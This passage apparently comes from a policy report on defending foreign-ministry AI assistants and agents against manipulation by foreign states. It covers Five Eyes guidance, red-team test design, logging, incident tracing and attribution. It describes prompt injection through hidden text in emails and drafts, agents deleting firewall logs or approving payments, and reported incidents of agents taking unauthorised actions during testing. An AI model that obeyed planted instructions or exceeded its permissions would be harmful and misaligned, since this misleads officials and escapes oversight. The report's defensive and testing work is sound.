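Monitoring between these tests is less developed. In a March report based on three workshops and the research literature, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

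### The Five Eyes guidance

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May 2026 with cyber security agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It divides the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a fictional scenario.

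| Risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits a procurement agent's access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Settings are unsafe, or the parts of a system are poorly separated | An agent relies on a permission check from start-up, so a compromised scheduling component can reach customer accounts |
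| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way or obeys a manipulative request | An agent that installs patches also deletes the firewall logs because a user asked it to |
| Structure | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's invented output, and one then selects a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why the system acted | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't reveal which one made the mistake |

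The categories describe weaknesses regardless of who exploits them, so a foreign state could use several at once. For example, an attacker who plants an instruction in an email relies on the agent's behaviour, and the agent's privileges determine how much damage follows.

Many of the recommended controls limit what a manipulated agent can do. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, the narrowest permissions its task allows and credentials that expire when the job ends. It should not be able to raise its own privileges or write to its own logs. Developers should separate the agent that reads from the one that acts, much as FIDES does. The agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

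Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies recommend filters for hidden instructions and a clear order of priority among instructions, but attackers have repeatedly defeated both. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several AI agents. If those agents run on the same model, one malicious text may fool them all.

The guidance also focuses on systems that can take actions. It mostly does not cover chatbots that only summarise foreign documents, even though a summary can be enough to mislead an official.

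### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they don't define either term. They also give detailed controls for high-impact actions, which few agents would need if everyone followed this advice. Perhaps the agencies expect that many organisations won't follow it, or that a task that looks harmless at first may become riskier.

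American departments have moved faster than this. In February, Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, said, "We're going to roll out agentic AI", according to FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. The department's 2025 inventory did not explicitly list any agents. By late 2026, its Beacon agent was handling personnel and relocation requests. It is hard to call this work non-sensitive, because the requests reveal where diplomats will live and when.

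GenAI.mil is cleared for sensitive unclassified data, and staff have built more than 100,000 agents on it. Any of these agents that uses such data goes beyond the advice, which the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, helped write. The advice matters less for agents that are only saved instructions.

The main argument for caution is that agents are hard to test reliably. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". They advise departments to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. A ministry can follow this advice and still use agents. For example, it could let an agent propose changes to personnel records for months before allowing it to make any.

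The opposing argument is that delay also harms security. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes many incidents in which attackers used AI agents against targets that included federal agencies. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes John Harmon of the security company Elastic, who argues that defenders can't answer machine-speed attacks with only human-speed processes. Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infecting a computer.

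Harmon has a commercial interest because his company sells security software, but eight minutes is too short for a team that learns of an alarm by email. His argument supports agents that defend networks, but gives much less support to an agent that reads foreign letters and can send email. CISA found that the attackers' tools speed up familiar methods, and its urgent advice includes familiar measures such as patching and better authentication.

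Delay, like overly strict controls, can push staff towards public chatbots. State Department employees were experimenting with them in 2022, two years before StateChat. This is a good reason to approve a useful chatbot quickly. There is less pressure to approve agents, because few employees could give a public agent the power to approve leave or change records. FDD doesn't want to slow adoption, but it supports giving each agent only the autonomy its task requires. In practice, that would come close to the Five Eyes advice for most agents in a foreign ministry.

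### Unfinished standards

NIST is developing AI overlays for its control catalogue. Each overlay selects controls for one kind of system and adds guidance on applying them. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

NIST (2026) started with predictive AI and issued an outline for that overlay in January. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), listed no finished overlay when NIST updated it that month. In March, FDD wrote that agencies were already deploying agents while the agent overlays were still in development. NIST may have released drafts since then. According to NIST, organisations will be free to choose how many of the suggestions to adopt. An agency could still make an overlay a condition of its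 own approvals.

CAISI, the NIST centre that measured agent hijacking in 2025, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* argues that this makes agent risk a matter of regulatory compliance, which seems premature because the initiative will produce voluntary guidelines. (CAISI has since become CAISSI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

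A related NIST proposal would help investigators by giving AI agents their own identities, so that they no longer run anonymously under shared credentials (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*).

Britain has a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI has published baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The Five Eyes agencies include both in their reading list. Neither was written specifically for AI assistants that read letters from a hostile government.

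### An adequate test

The Five Eyes agencies recommend attack tests based on realistic threats. FDD would extend official penetration tests to hidden instructions, misuse of tools, poisoned memory and attacks that spread between agents. A department still has to decide how many attempts to make and what counts as a failure. The following steps would cover the attacks described so far:

1. **Begin with outcomes that the department can't accept.** These could include a cable reaching a foreign ministry or a treaty summary with a clause missing. FDD borrows this approach from Idaho National Laboratory, which developed it for industrial systems.
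2. **Attack the whole workflow.** Testers need the department's own instructions, tools, permissions and file converters. They should also include the official who reviews the answer.
3. **Let the attackers adapt.** They should see each result, revise their text and try again, for at least as long as a real attacker could continue unnoticed.
4. **Use what actually arrives.** If an embassy receives scanned letters in Arabic and spreadsheets in French, English text files are a poor substitute.
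5. **Look for distorted answers as well as forbidden actions.** Testers can put known facts in a document and check whether they survive in the summary, with the right emphasis.
6. **Measure ordinary work too.** An assistant that refuses every foreign document would pass the other tests.

The department should report both the success rate per attempt and the success rate per campaign, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose testers make 50 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 1% however the successes are distributed, but the campaign rate is 5% if all ten are in one scenario and 50% if they are in ten different scenarios.

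Covering every combination of language and file type takes many tests. Six languages and five file types make 30 combinations, so 300 scenarios allow only ten for each. If no attack succeeded in any of the 300, and the scenarios were independent, the department could claim with 95% confidence that the overall campaign success rate was below about 1%. For scanned Arabic letters alone, ten scenarios without a success could still mean a true rate as high as 26%. It therefore makes sense to devote more of the tests to the material that reaches the most sensitive work.

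Tests can cause incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 disclosures between July and October 2026 in which four AI companies reported unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. In Anthropic's case, the test machines had a live internet connection, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A department should test on an isolated copy of its assistant that holds only invented secrets, and check the isolation before the first test attack.

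### Supplier duties

A department needs to know when the supplier changes the assistant so that it can repeat its tests at the right time. Its contract should therefore fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before any update and keep the old version available for a while. The contract should also give the department's testers access and require the supplier to report intrusions within a set number of hours, because a promise to report "promptly" is too vague to enforce during a crisis.

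FDD wants the government to require an AI bill of materials, which would list a model's training data, the earlier models it derives from and the companies that supplied its parts. The Five Eyes agencies recommend similar lists for software. A department could use such a list to find out whether an American product was built on a Chinese open-weight model. The list would be far less useful against poisoning, because an entry such as "public web text" would not reveal a few hundred altered pages.

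Add-ons need the same attention as models. FDD reports that the security company Koi found 824 malicious or unauthorised "skills" among about 10,700 on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agents. (The title of the Koi report FDD cites gives 341, perhaps an earlier count.) The Five Eyes agencies advise restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

A department should also ask how well the supplier could resist state hackers, measured for example on RAND's scale. The department needs evidence from an independent assessor, since a company has an interest in rating itself generously.

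### Whether manipulation counts as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The practices deal mainly with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. Manipulation by a foreign state is therefore mostly outside the document's main subject.

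Manipulation of an AI assistant can still be an ordinary cyber security incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cyber security incidents, where a system or its information is the target. Federal agencies already have legal duties to report cyber security incidents. A hidden instruction that falsifies a summary would plausibly qualify, since it harms the integrity of information. A false article on a public website is harder to classify, because its publisher has not interfered with any government system.

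When an agent sends a strange email, nobody knows at first whether hidden text caused it. Responders should follow the same procedure in either case until they can determine the cause from the logs. They can start from the sample plans for poisoned training data and prompt injection in the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry group.

### What to log

Investigators need enough detail to follow a piece of text from the outside world to the person who relied on it.

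| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Every document, web page and memory in the context, with its origin and a digital fingerprint | Which answers could the planted text have affected? |
| The request and the full answer | What did the official ask, and what came back? |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions | What was different when the incident happened? |
| Tool calls and approvals | What did the agent do, and who allowed it? |
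| Files, emails and later answers that reused the output | Who may have relied on it? |

The logs should be kept on a separate system that neither the assistant nor an intruder in the document store can alter. A mail server's record of a message is better evidence than the assistant's output saying it was sent. The logs will also contain cables and negotiators' questions, so they need at least as much protection as the most sensitive material in them.

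Departments should keep these records for longer than a few weeks. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. A department that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs of the Gemini breach left to examine. Both breaches were accidents, and a state trying to avoid discovery might remain hidden for much longer.

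### Tracing affected summaries and decisions

Suppose the southern ministry finds hidden text in the northern fishing draft three weeks after it arrived. Responders should remove the draft from the search index and suspend any tool that could send data out, but keep an untouched copy of the file as evidence. Then they can trace its effects:

1. Search the logs for every answer that had the draft in its context.
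2. Find the documents, emails and saved memories that reused those answers.
3. Search again for answers that had any of those items in their context, and repeat until the search finds nothing new.
4. List the people who read the results. Ask them about meetings and phone calls, which may have left no record.
5. Check the decisions that are still open or hardest to reverse before the rest.

The answers on this list were exposed to the hidden text, but it may not have changed them. Responders can run the same request with and without the hidden text and compare the results. They need several runs of each, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. They also need the original model version, so the contract should require that it stay available. Even then, the comparison can only suggest what happened the first time, so an official should check the important answers against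 the sources.

Switching off the whole assistant could achieve the attacker's aim if that aim was to obstruct the ministry during the talks, even though it would be safer in one sense. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations can suspend an entire AI system unnecessarily when they can't see clearly what is happening in an incident. Saul (2026), who leads incident response at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to map their data flows before an incident and decide which parts they can isolate.

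### Warning allies

A ministry should warn an ally as soon as it has good reason to think the ally received the same text, relied on an affected briefing or uses the same compromised component. It doesn't need to know who was responsible. The warning can contain the document's fingerprint, the models affected and a corrected version of anything the ministry had shared. The full attack text should go through a protected channel, since others could copy it.

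Investigators may want to delay warning allies, because a leak could prompt the attacker to delete evidence. A delay of a day or two may be reasonable if no ally is about to act on false information. If one is, the correction should go out immediately, if necessary without an explanation of how the error arose.

### Attribution

Attribution requires judging whether somebody meant to manipulate an assistant, who planted the text, and whether a state directed them. The best evidence of intent is how the text was worded and concealed. To identify who planted it, investigators can compare the file's revision history, email headers and servers with those of known groups. Evidence of state direction, which was missing in the GuardBreaker case, will often have to come from intelligence sources.

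At each stage, investigators should also test other explanations, such as a contaminated source document, an outside consultant or a third country using a stolen mailbox. They should state their confidence in each judgement separately, because an accusation that depends on several uncertain judgements is less certain than any one of them. Suppose a government is 90% sure that the text was meant for an assistant, 80% sure which group planted it if that is right, and 60% sure that a state directed the group if both earlier judgements are right. It is then only 43% sure of the full accusation but 72% sure of the group's involvement, so it could reasonably tell its allies which group it suspects while leaving open who gave the order.
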